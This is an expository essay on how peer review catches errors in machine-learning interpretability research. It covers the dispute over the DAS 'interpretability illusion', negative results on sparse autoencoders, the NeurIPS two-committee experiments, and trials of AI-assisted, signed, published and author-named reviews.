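Seven researchers, five of whom had created DAS, wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They rejected the word "illusion" and argued that a patch that works through a normally silent pathway is a discovery about the network's geometry. They also raised three narrower objections.

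The first objection was that the test rejects correct directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), is correct. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would count the correct direction as an illusion.

This calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a direction of length one, and the remainder has a length of about 0.45. If the remainder is rescaled to length one, it moves the output all the way to 5, and the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does rescale, but they write that this makes the problem worse, whereas in this example rescaling removes the problem. However, the rescaled test also passes the illusory direction, because only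 one direction in the small network affects the output and every remainder therefore points the same way. The example shows that the test is useless in a network this small, which is less damaging than Wu and colleagues believed, since hundreds of directions matter in GPT-2.

Their second objection was that an intervention that flips only 4.2% of answers has found nothing. Interventions in their own studies routinely flipped far more, around 85% in one case. They added that the preference measure can mislead, because a model whose confidence slips from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost half its preference without changing any answer. That is true, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average in this task, and a 46.7% fall in the preference measure reduces those odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such an effect matters, since models often spread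 a signal over several components and three like this one would change the answer.

The third objection is the most convincing. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that forces the desired answer is easy to find when it has to fit only one pair, and it would probably fail on any other fact. Wu and colleagues would have trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

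They also repeated the main experiment and got nearly the same results: intervening in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP layer flipped 4%. The two groups agree on what happens in GPT-2 but disagree about what to call it. Makelov and colleagues had already granted that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden values swaps their roles. But they argued that in a real transformer, the rotation would have to mix separate components.

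The exchange was cordial, and Wu and colleagues thanked all three critics for comments on a draft, calling their contribution extremely valuable. It also produced practical advice for anyone using the method, which applies whether or not the effect is called an "illusion": removing the disconnected part and patching again, comparing with patching the whole component, and testing on examples that were not used to find the direction.

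### Sparse autoencoders after the first enthusiasm

Most of the people who found problems with sparse autoencoders had hoped the method would succeed, so the reassessment had no opposing camps. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had stated the attractive claim in its title. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built its programme around the method. In a progress update on the Alignment Forum, the team said its two main goals were to study the basic science of sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models.

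If an autoencoder's features are the concepts a model uses, they should be useful. One obvious test is to train a classifier on the strengths of the features and compare it with an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations. The feature-based classifier should do better when data are scarce or when new inputs differ from the training examples, because it has less to learn if it relies on a real concept.

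Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for that advantage in several difficult settings and did not find a consistent one. Simple methods also matched autoencoders at detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. In a forum post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that early results repeatedly favoured the autoencoder, but the improvement disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines. They had published a more favourable post a few months earlier, and called the new results ["substantially more negative"].

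Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task. They tested whether autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in user requests that differed from the training data. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. It published the findings as a forum post because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper. If journals and conferences had been the only outlets, one of the field's most influential negative results might have stayed inside the company.

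Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both used random controls to challenge a different claim, that a high interpretability score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. A referee in 2023 could have asked for the same control, because researchers had already shown in 2018, as Makelov and colleagues recall, that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers gave similar results for trained and untrained classifiers.

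Sparse autoencoders may still have other uses. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule them out, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a report by Goodfire on using sparse autoencoders to detect personal information at the company Rakuten. But little published work had challenged the original optimism. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that most favourable studies had examined one example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour, and that there were surprisingly few negative results. Researchers had either rarely run the hard comparisons or rarely published them.

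### Reviewing forum posts in 2021

Several of these critiques appeared on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Readers there comment and vote on posts, but nobody has to review them. In 2021, three regular contributors, Shimi, Collman and Perret, started *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to review posts in depth and learn what peer review for the field might look like.

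The reviewers worked in public and signed their reviews. One review covered "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a speculative post about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. The post had no experiment to repeat, so a reviewer could examine only its reasoning.

One reader worried that public review would make authors uncomfortable and discourage them from writing. The reply was that people who publish on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, though warning them first was a good policy.

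The project did not become permanent. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* describes it as a round of in-depth peer review that Shimi had led. In a later discussion, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, participants were still looking for a workable process. Some doubted that there would ever be one, because useful reviewers would have to know more than the authors, and the few people who did had other work they considered more important. One participant expected forum reviews to engage poorly with the details of technical papers because most commenters did not know enough machine learning.

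The critiques of patching and autoencoders on the same forums were full of technical detail, but their writers had already done the research and were using the forums to publish it. The 2021 reviewers were trying to review other authors' work carefully as a service to them, and volunteers get much less in return for that. Distill's editors had run into the same shortage of volunteers.

### Where the decisive objection first appeared

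The table lists ten claims from interpretability or closely related work that somebody later narrowed or overturned. It includes an objection only if a later experiment supported it, the authors accepted it, or the paper changed. It leaves out reactions to the 2026 workspace paper, which are too recent to judge, and errors that authors corrected on their own pages without naming who found them.

| Claim | What went wrong | First public objection |
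|---|---|---|
| Attention weights show why a classifier made a prediction | Very different weights can give the same prediction | New paper, by Jain and Wallace |
| Attention is not explanation | No trained model had produced the substitute weights | Blog post, by Wiegreffe and Pinter |
| A successful subspace patch locates a feature | It can work through a dormant pathway | Forum post, by Lange, Makelov and Nanda |
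| Sparse autoencoders help classifiers in difficult conditions | Strong simple baselines do as well | New paper, by Kantamneni and colleagues |
| High automatic scores show that an autoencoder found learned features | Untrained networks score about as well | New paper, by Heap and colleagues |
| A truth direction covers factual statements in general | It fails on statements that require counting | New paper, by Poulis and colleagues |
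| Robust features are useless when adversarial targets are random | The attack leaks information into the labels | Comment in Distill's discussion article, by Goh |
| Adversarial examples are features and not bugs | Some are bugs | Comment in Distill's discussion article, by Nakkiran |
| A toy model has three natural ways to store two features | There is a fourth | Comment appended to Anthropic's paper, by McGrath |
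| A circuit in GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name | The experiments measured only a preference between two names | Conference review on OpenReview |

Four of the ten objections came from new papers, three from solicited comments, two from unsolicited posts and one from a conference review. Uninvited critics therefore raised six of them, and these tended to be broader, questioning methods that many researchers were using. By contrast, two of the three solicited comments corrected a specific statement in one paper.

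Uninvited critics were often slower than invited ones. Researchers had treated attention as an explanation for at least three years before Jain and Wallace tested it, and demanding comparisons for sparse autoencoders took about two years. Among the invited critics, Goh and Nakkiran published their comments within three months of the paper, and McGrath worked from a draft. Inviting critics early seems to catch narrow errors before others build on them, but it does much less to challenge assumptions that the authors and invited critics share.

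Ten cases are too few for meaningful percentages, and these ten all became well known. The count is biased toward papers because an objection in a new paper is easier to find and cite than one in the middle of an OpenReview thread. My classification rule adds to this bias, since an objection usually needs a further experiment before anyone accepts it, and conference reviewers rarely have time to run one.

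The table includes no confidential reviews. Both 2019 papers on attention went through conferences that keep reviews private, so a referee may have raised the same points first. Authors may also have already known about an error, as Ilyas and colleagues knew about the leak. The one conference review in the table is known mainly from a reader's later recollection. The table also includes only objections that held up, not mistaken ones such as the calculation by Wu and colleagues, so it cannot show which kind of critic is right most often.

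## Experiments on reviewer agreement at machine-learning conferences

A review thread shows what one set of reviewers decided, but not whether another set would have decided the same. To find out, NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Other conferences have run experiments on discussion between reviewers and help for reviewers. These studies show how noisy conference reviewing is as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of publishing reviews, because none of them compared published reviews with private ones.

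### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two committees. Both committees judged each of these papers separately, and the authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed about 43 of them.

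The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed 882 duplicated papers. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew a second copy existed. The committees disagreed about 203 of the papers.

The table scales both results to 100 submissions. The chance columns show what would be expected if each committee had accepted the same number of papers but picked them at random.

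| Per 100 submissions | 2014 | 2014 by chance | 2021 | 2021 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Only one accepts | 25.9 | 38.7 | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Neither accepts | 60.8 | 54.5 | 65.8 | 59.7 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects | 49% | 74% | 51% | 77% |

In 2021, each committee accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If two committees chose at random at that rate, they would both accept about 5% of papers (0.227 × 0.227) and disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual committees both accepted 11% and disagreed on 23%, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

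The committees agreed on 77% of papers, but committees choosing at random would have agreed on 65%, because most papers are rejected. The 2014 figures are also rough because each committee accepted just over 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence think a second committee could accept anywhere from 38% to 62% of the papers the first accepted.

The 2021 split rate may be slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The rate could also be too high if some authors neglected the copy with the worse reviews. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher score, but NeurIPS accepted just two of those papers, so neglect can explain very few of the splits.

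The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. An oral presentation is therefore weak evidence that a paper is better than other accepted papers. It is also not strange for one conference to reject a paper that the next one highlights, as happened to the paper on feature absorption.

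ICLR has never run an experiment like this, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate what the result would be. The model separates what a paper's reviewers agree on from what they don't, then simulates two committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, and this rate showed no robust trend over the period even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

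Huang also tested the method on the conditions of the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, but the true figure was 26.6%. The real ICLR figure is therefore probably somewhat higher than the estimate. It still seems similar to the figure for NeurIPS, which publishes less of its review process, so there is no sign that ICLR's openness has a large effect on consistency in either direction, though an estimate this rough could easily miss a modest one.

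### What discussion changes

At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers rarely changed their scores after the authors replied. According to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), reviewers took part in the later discussion for 34% of 12,154 reviews and changed the score in 10%. ICLR reviewers now change their scores more often. Kargaran and colleagues examined more than 73,000 before-and-after scores from 2024 and 2025 and found that reviewers raised 23% of scores in 2025, up from 17% in 2024.

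Most of the score changes were small and near the borderline, such as from 5 to 6. Even so, in both years, more than 40% of the papers in the top 5% before the rebuttals fell out of it afterwards.

In 2025 the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper also shrank, from about 1.46 points to 1.33. In the statistical model that Kargaran and colleagues used to predict score increases, the average score of the other reviewers had more than twice the weight of a rebuttal that clarified a point with evidence (0.55 against 0.23). *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, a 2019 study of a large language-processing conference, found the same movement towards the average and called it conformity bias. The study suggests hiding the reviews from other reviewers, so that only the authors' reply can change a reviewer's mind. Without a comparison group of reviewers who cannot see the other reviews,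 score changes cannot be used to separate conformity from persuasion.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways the outcome. They worked with ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, and used 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores.

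1. For 755 papers, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion, and later asked the most negative reviewer to join.
2. For the other 789, they asked the same two people in the opposite order.
3. They compared the acceptance rates. Both groups heard from similar reviewers, so a difference should come from the order.

Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment. Many ignored the request, but enough complied to change who spoke first. The most positive reviewer started 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

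ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, the opposite of what herding would produce. The difference could well be chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a supporter speak first runs from an acceptance rate 8 percentage points lower to one 1 point higher, so any advantage must be small.

The reviewers did converge, though. The spread of scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. The first speaker and the other reviewers moved towards each other's positions. The trial therefore rules out the first speaker's influence as the cause of the convergence, but not the influence of visible scores, since reviewers in both groups could see each other's reviews. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study by Teplitskiy and others, which found that social influence strongly affects experts'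 evaluations.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewing the same papers agreed only slightly more after discussion. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. If discussion helped reviewers find the right answer, the committees should have moved closer together. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2000 study of medical care, in which discussion made pairs of reviewers agree more with each other but no more with other pairs.

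The 2014 data may contain the same effect. Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + general leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper.

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half of the remaining variation, 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), came from individual reviewers' opinions. Cortes and Lawrence considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they measured between the committees, since the model gives a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50.

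However, 0.50 is the model's prediction for two individual reviewers. Each committee's score was an average over at least three, which should cancel much of the individual opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The committees agreed much less than that. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee had influenced each other, so the model's estimate of paper quality included their shared opinion. Huang gives the same explanation for an overestimate of consistency at ICLR.

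Four final scores of 6 on OpenReview are not four independent judgements. When all the reviewers in a thread come to agree, their agreement may be weak evidence of what four other people would have thought.

### Longer reviews and unchanged decisions

During its 2025 round, ICLR ran a randomised trial of an AI agent that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the agent from five language models and describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). It checked reviews for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received its suggestions about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore them. Authors and area chairs never saw the suggestions.

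For each paper, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected none, half or all of the reviews to receive feedback. About 16% of the selected reviews received no feedback, usually because the feedback system found nothing to improve.

| | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 22,467 | 22,364 |
| Revised before the authors saw them | 26.6% of those that received feedback | 9.4% |
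| Average words added | 21 | 7 |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal period | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Acceptance rate of the papers | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance between papers with at least one selected review and papers with none was not statistically significant. The feedback clearly led to more revision and slightly longer conversations, but it is harder to say whether it led to better criticism. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But those pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, while reviewers as a whole adopted about 18%.

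Nearly half of the suggestions were to make a methodological concern more specific. The system seldom flagged misunderstandings of the paper, because its designers required a direct quotation as proof. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system flagged that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question is more specific, but the trial did not measure whether such changes made reviews more accurate.

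ICML ran its own trial in 2026, described by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. It used papers whose authors would allow reviewers to use language models for limited purposes, such as understanding the paper or polishing their reviews. The trial randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to reviewers who could not use language models and left 15,191 under the permissive rule.

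ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved that advantage. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. Length is a poor measure of quality, which also weakens the case for the ICLR feedback system.

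The ICML trial compares two rules, and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. In a sample of reviews, an AI-text detector classified 52% as human-written for papers under the ban, against 37% for papers under the permissive rule. The ban changed behaviour, but the trial cannot show what would happen if everyone obeyed it.

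In its 2026 round, the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. This result comes from a survey of opinion, and there was no comparison group because every paper received an AI review. The 2026 NeurIPS experiment includes a comparison group by randomly assigning reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with a more structured one.

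### Carelessness and differing standards

Two committees may reach different decisions on a paper because one was careless or because they have different standards. A careless reviewer misreads a result or misses a flaw, and should concede when someone points out the mistake. Reviewers with different standards can agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about whether to accept it.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split, and received answers about 99 of the 203 splits. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair side with the other committee. The 7% is probably too low, because people are often reluctant to admit mistakes. Some splits happened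 because one committee found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

Better evidence comes from the decisions that the chairs marked as marginal before they knew about the experiment. Counting those decisions as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare individual criticisms in the public reviews of 298 papers from the same experiment. Only 34% of reviewers' points also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the distinct issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A language model judged that the paper clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against it. Some of those criticisms may have been fair at the time, because the model read the final versions, and authors could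 have added the missing material after review.

Kim and colleagues mention a starker test at another machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

Careful reviewers can still overlap little, because reviewers with limited time and different expertise will find different real problems. The half of the variation that Cortes and Lawrence call subjective mixes such differences with mistakes, because their model counts anything that one reviewer does not share with the others. Standards also seem to vary between fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) finds that ICLR papers with the same average score have different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Reviewers in some areas may score more harshly, or area chairs may be using information that is not in the scores.

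For exploratory papers, differing standards should be the larger source of disagreement. Reviewers of a faster algorithm mostly agree that it should be faster and can argue about the measurements, but reviewers of a paper that proposes a new kind of feature may disagree about whether a striking pattern counts as evidence. None of these experiments has separate results for exploratory papers, but one result from 2014 suggests this. NeurIPS asked reviewers for an overall score and, separately, whether the work was different enough to have a major impact. The correlation between the committees was 0.55 for the overall score and 0.27 for the impact question. The gap may partly be due to the impact question allowing only two answers.

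Reviewers may be just as careless with exploratory papers, but these experiments will often fail to detect it. If neither committee thinks to ask for a control on a random network, both may accept the paper, and the experiment will record agreement. Two committees could easily have agreed on early sparse autoencoder work without either one questioning its interpretability scores.

This makes consistency a risky target. Liu and colleagues built a checklist from criticisms that reviewers of the same paper tend to share, had a language model fill it in, and gave it to 20 people who were ranking papers. Participants ordered 48% of pairs differently from NeurIPS without the checklist and 22% with it, though NeurIPS's own ranking is noisy. One broad checklist item is whether the comparisons with baselines and the best existing methods are adequate. That is a sensible question for most papers, but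 it would lead every reviewer of exploratory work to raise an objection that suits such work badly.

Liu and colleagues recognise that a shared checklist can introduce a shared bias. Cortes and Lawrence argue more broadly that if reviewers are going to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that they do not always count against the same kind of paper. Disagreement among reviewers may also help a paper. *Paper Copilot* reports that among ICLR papers with average scores just below the borderline, those with a wider range of scores were more likely to be accepted.

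If an unusual but sound paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance would be zero if every conference consistently applied the same mistaken standard. Independent decisions also help weak papers that are resubmitted repeatedly, and each attempt takes the authors months and requires another set of reviewers.

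## Trials of signed and published reviews, and of author reputation

Medical journals have randomly assigned some reviewers to sign their reviews or have them published, then measured what changed. Machine-learning conferences have not run such trials. Researchers in economics and computer science have run similar experiments that varied the author names shown to reviewers. None of these trials used interpretability papers, but they are the best evidence on whether openness itself alters a reviewer's judgement.

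People use "open review" for several changes to peer review. *The present and future of peer review* separates signed review, in which reviewers give their names, from transparent review, in which a journal publishes the reports. A third change, letting reviewers see who wrote the paper, is so common in public commentary that people often don't mention it.

| Form of review | Are reviewers named? | Can the public read the reports? | Do reviewers know the authors? |
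|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | No | Yes | Officially not |
| Distill | If they wished | Yes, for published articles | Probably |
| Comments and essays on Anthropic's papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traditional medical journal | No | No | Usually |

A trial of one of these changes is poor evidence about the other two.

### Asking reviewers to sign

van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, ran the best-known trial of signing at the BMJ, a large general medical journal. They took 125 consecutive papers, picked two reviewers for each and chose at random which of the two would have to reveal their name to the authors. All the reviewers knew who the authors were, and the reports stayed private. Two editors and the paper's corresponding author then rated each review on seven questions, such as whether it dealt with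 the method and backed up its comments. They did not know which reviewer had agreed to sign.

The editors gave the signed reviews 3.09 out of 5 on average and the anonymous ones 3.06. The trial was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 in either direction, and the journal had decided beforehand that anything below 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Signing mainly affected whether reviewers would take part. Of the reviewers the journal first approached, 35% declined if they had to sign and 23% if they did not. Nine of the 44 who declined to sign said their main reason was opposition to open review.

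In a trial with a different design, reported in 2000, the editor of the *British Journal of Psychiatry* first asked 322 reviewers whether they would let authors know their names, and 245 (76%) agreed. The journal then randomised their reviews, so that authors learned the reviewer's name for some and not for others. This kept refusals out of the comparison, but the result applies only to reviewers willing to sign.

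Signed reviews in that trial were slightly better, more courteous and took longer to write. The largest difference was in the verdicts, with reviewers recommending rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones. The trial assigned papers to signed or unsigned review at random, so differences between the papers are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Reviewers who sign may read more carefully and find more to like, or they may not want to upset anyone. The trial had no independent measure of the papers' merit to distinguish between these explanations.

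The reviewers who had refused to sign also wrote 57 reviews during the trial, which scored 2.78, lower than those from either group. This suggests that a journal might lose little when reviewers who refuse to sign drop out.

Godlee, a co-author of the BMJ trial who favours open review, counted five trials, four of which found no difference in quality and one an improvement. Godlee also acknowledged that signing seems to increase both refusals and favourable recommendations. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found reports about 5% better at a journal with open review than at one without, but it is less useful here because the two journals cover different subjects.

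Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that their rating form cannot measure accuracy, so a review full of mistakes could score well. They cite an earlier trial that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers who had to sign were no better at detecting the paper's errors, and reviewers in every group commented on only about two of its weaknesses on average. Of all these results, this one bears most directly on the second of the three tests, whether review catches real errors.

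### Publishing the reports

The BMJ next tested publishing signed reviews. van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted…*, randomised 558 papers submitted in 1999 and 2000, of which 471 completed the trial with one review each. All BMJ reviewers already signed the reports that authors received, so the groups differed only in that reviewers in one group learned, after agreeing to review, that their signed report might appear online if the journal published the paper.

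The table shows the open or more open group first in each pair.

| | BMJ, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trial varied | Whether authors learned the reviewer's name | Whether authors learned the reviewer's name | Whether a signed report might go online |
| Reviews rated by editors | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality, out of 5 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 3.40 v 3.36 |
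| Time spent | Similar | 123 v 99 minutes | 182 v 157 minutes |
| Did not recommend rejection | 56% v 51% | 82% v 67% | 62% v 57% |

The leniency gap has the same direction in all three trials but is statistically significant only in the psychiatry trial. Reviewers spent 25 minutes longer on a review when it might be published, but the reviews were not noticeably better.

The 2010 paper also reports that 55% of the people invited declined. They replied before knowing which group they would be in, and the rate was almost the same in both, so the figure is weak evidence that publication deters reviewers. Many of those who declined said they were too busy. The invitation did describe the study, so the possibility of publication may have put some people off, but the trial can't show how many. Van Rooyen and colleagues add that the people who accepted might be those whom publication affects least.

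Both BMJ trials tested signed reviews. Elsevier, a large academic publisher, ran a pilot closer to ICLR's system. From 2014, five of its journals published the reports on accepted papers (one had started in 2012). Referees could not opt out of publication, but they could choose whether to sign their reports. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot, and checked the results against five similar journals that had not taken part.

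After adjusting for trends over time, Bravo and colleagues found that the pilot had no significant overall effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9% at the five pilot journals, but the comparison journals had the same decline, which seems to come from a growing number of requests. The pilot was not randomised, so something else that changed at the five journals could have hidden an effect.

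Only 8.1% of the referees let the journals print their names, and their recommendations were much more favourable than those of the other referees. Referees decided whether to be named after writing their reviews, so they were probably more willing to sign favourable ones. A reader who saw only the signed reports would greatly overestimate how favourable the referees were overall.

Referees without a doctorate or professorship, who were probably younger or outside universities, did respond to the pilot. They had been a little harsher than professors before it and became more lenient during it. In the statistical model, the pilot multiplied their odds of giving a more favourable recommendation by about 1.9 relative to professors. Bravo and colleagues call such effects minor, but they could matter more in interpretability, where many researchers fit that description.

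In 2006, *Nature* invited authors to post their submissions for public comment while ordinary review went ahead. About 5% of authors took part, and 54% of their papers received at least one comment, so fewer than 3% of eligible papers got any. Outside comments are similarly scarce on OpenReview. Publishing referees' reports has been better received. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) mention in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that a decade later, *Nature* found 60% of its reviewers comfortable with their reports becoming public if they could withhold their names.

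In 2025 *Nature* made it standard to publish reviewer reports with new research papers. The biology journal *eLife* has gone further since 2023. Its editors choose which papers to review, and it publishes them all, with their reviews, without an accept or reject decision. That policy would have made public many of the critical reports that Distill's rules kept private. Both policies show that a prominent journal can publish its reviews, but neither has a randomised comparison group, so they do not yet show whether publication improves the reviews.

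### One paper under two names

The trials that varied authors' names found much larger effects. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote a finance paper together. A journal sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent about 3,300 invitations and collected 534 reports. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

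The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Every reviewer read the same paper, and the differences are far too large to be chance, so they must come from the name. Reviewers could not have been trying to win Smith's favour, because their reports were anonymous. Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone spreads to whatever they do.

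Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the manuscript's organisation and to its figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. Smith's long record of good work makes it reasonable to trust Smith somewhat more on points that a reviewer cannot check, but it does not justify these higher ratings. The effect did not depend on the reviewer's experience, as measured by how often other researchers had cited the reviewer's own work.

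The evidence that reviewers penalize unknown authors is weaker than the evidence that they favor famous ones. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua, the unknown author, judged the paper less harshly. This offset part of the penalty, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was not statistically significant. The advantage for Smith, the famous author, remained. The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so its gap of 42 percentage points is not a good guide to the size of the effect in general.

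### Famous authors at computer-science conferences

The 2017 WSDM conference on web search and data mining ran a broader test with real submissions. Tomkins and colleagues divided the reviewers at random into a single-blind half, who could see the authors' names, and a double-blind half, who could not. Almost all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each half. The analysis had two steps:

1. Use the double-blind reviewers' average rating as an estimate of each paper's quality.
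2. Check whether single-blind reviewers favoured papers by prominent authors more than that estimate would predict.

A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. For example, a paper with a 25% chance of a positive review has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. Multiplying those odds by 2.10 gives 0.70, which is a 41% chance.

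Reviewers who saw authors' names were no more favourable on average, so prominent authors gained relative to everyone else. These reviewers also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and tended to choose those from top universities and companies. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many final decisions would have changed.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can detect bias where there is none, because two reviewers give a noisy estimate of a paper's quality. Suppose papers from a top company truly average 7 out of 10, other papers average 5, and one paper from each group gets 6 from the double-blind reviewers. If those scores are half signal and half noise, the best guess for each paper's quality is midway between its score and its group's average, which is 6.5 for the company's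 paper and 5.5 for the other. Fair single-blind reviewers would then tend to prefer the company's paper, and the method would wrongly detect bias.

The correlation between double-blind reviewers at WSDM was only 0.38. In simulations where reviewers agreed more closely, Stelmakh and colleagues found false alarms in far more than the intended 5% of tests, and in at least half of tests under some conditions. They do not claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. The Nobel experiment avoids this problem because its reviewers all judged the same paper, so the case for a reputation effect doesn't depend on WSDM. The estimated advantage for companies, 2.10, comes from WSDM and may well be too high.

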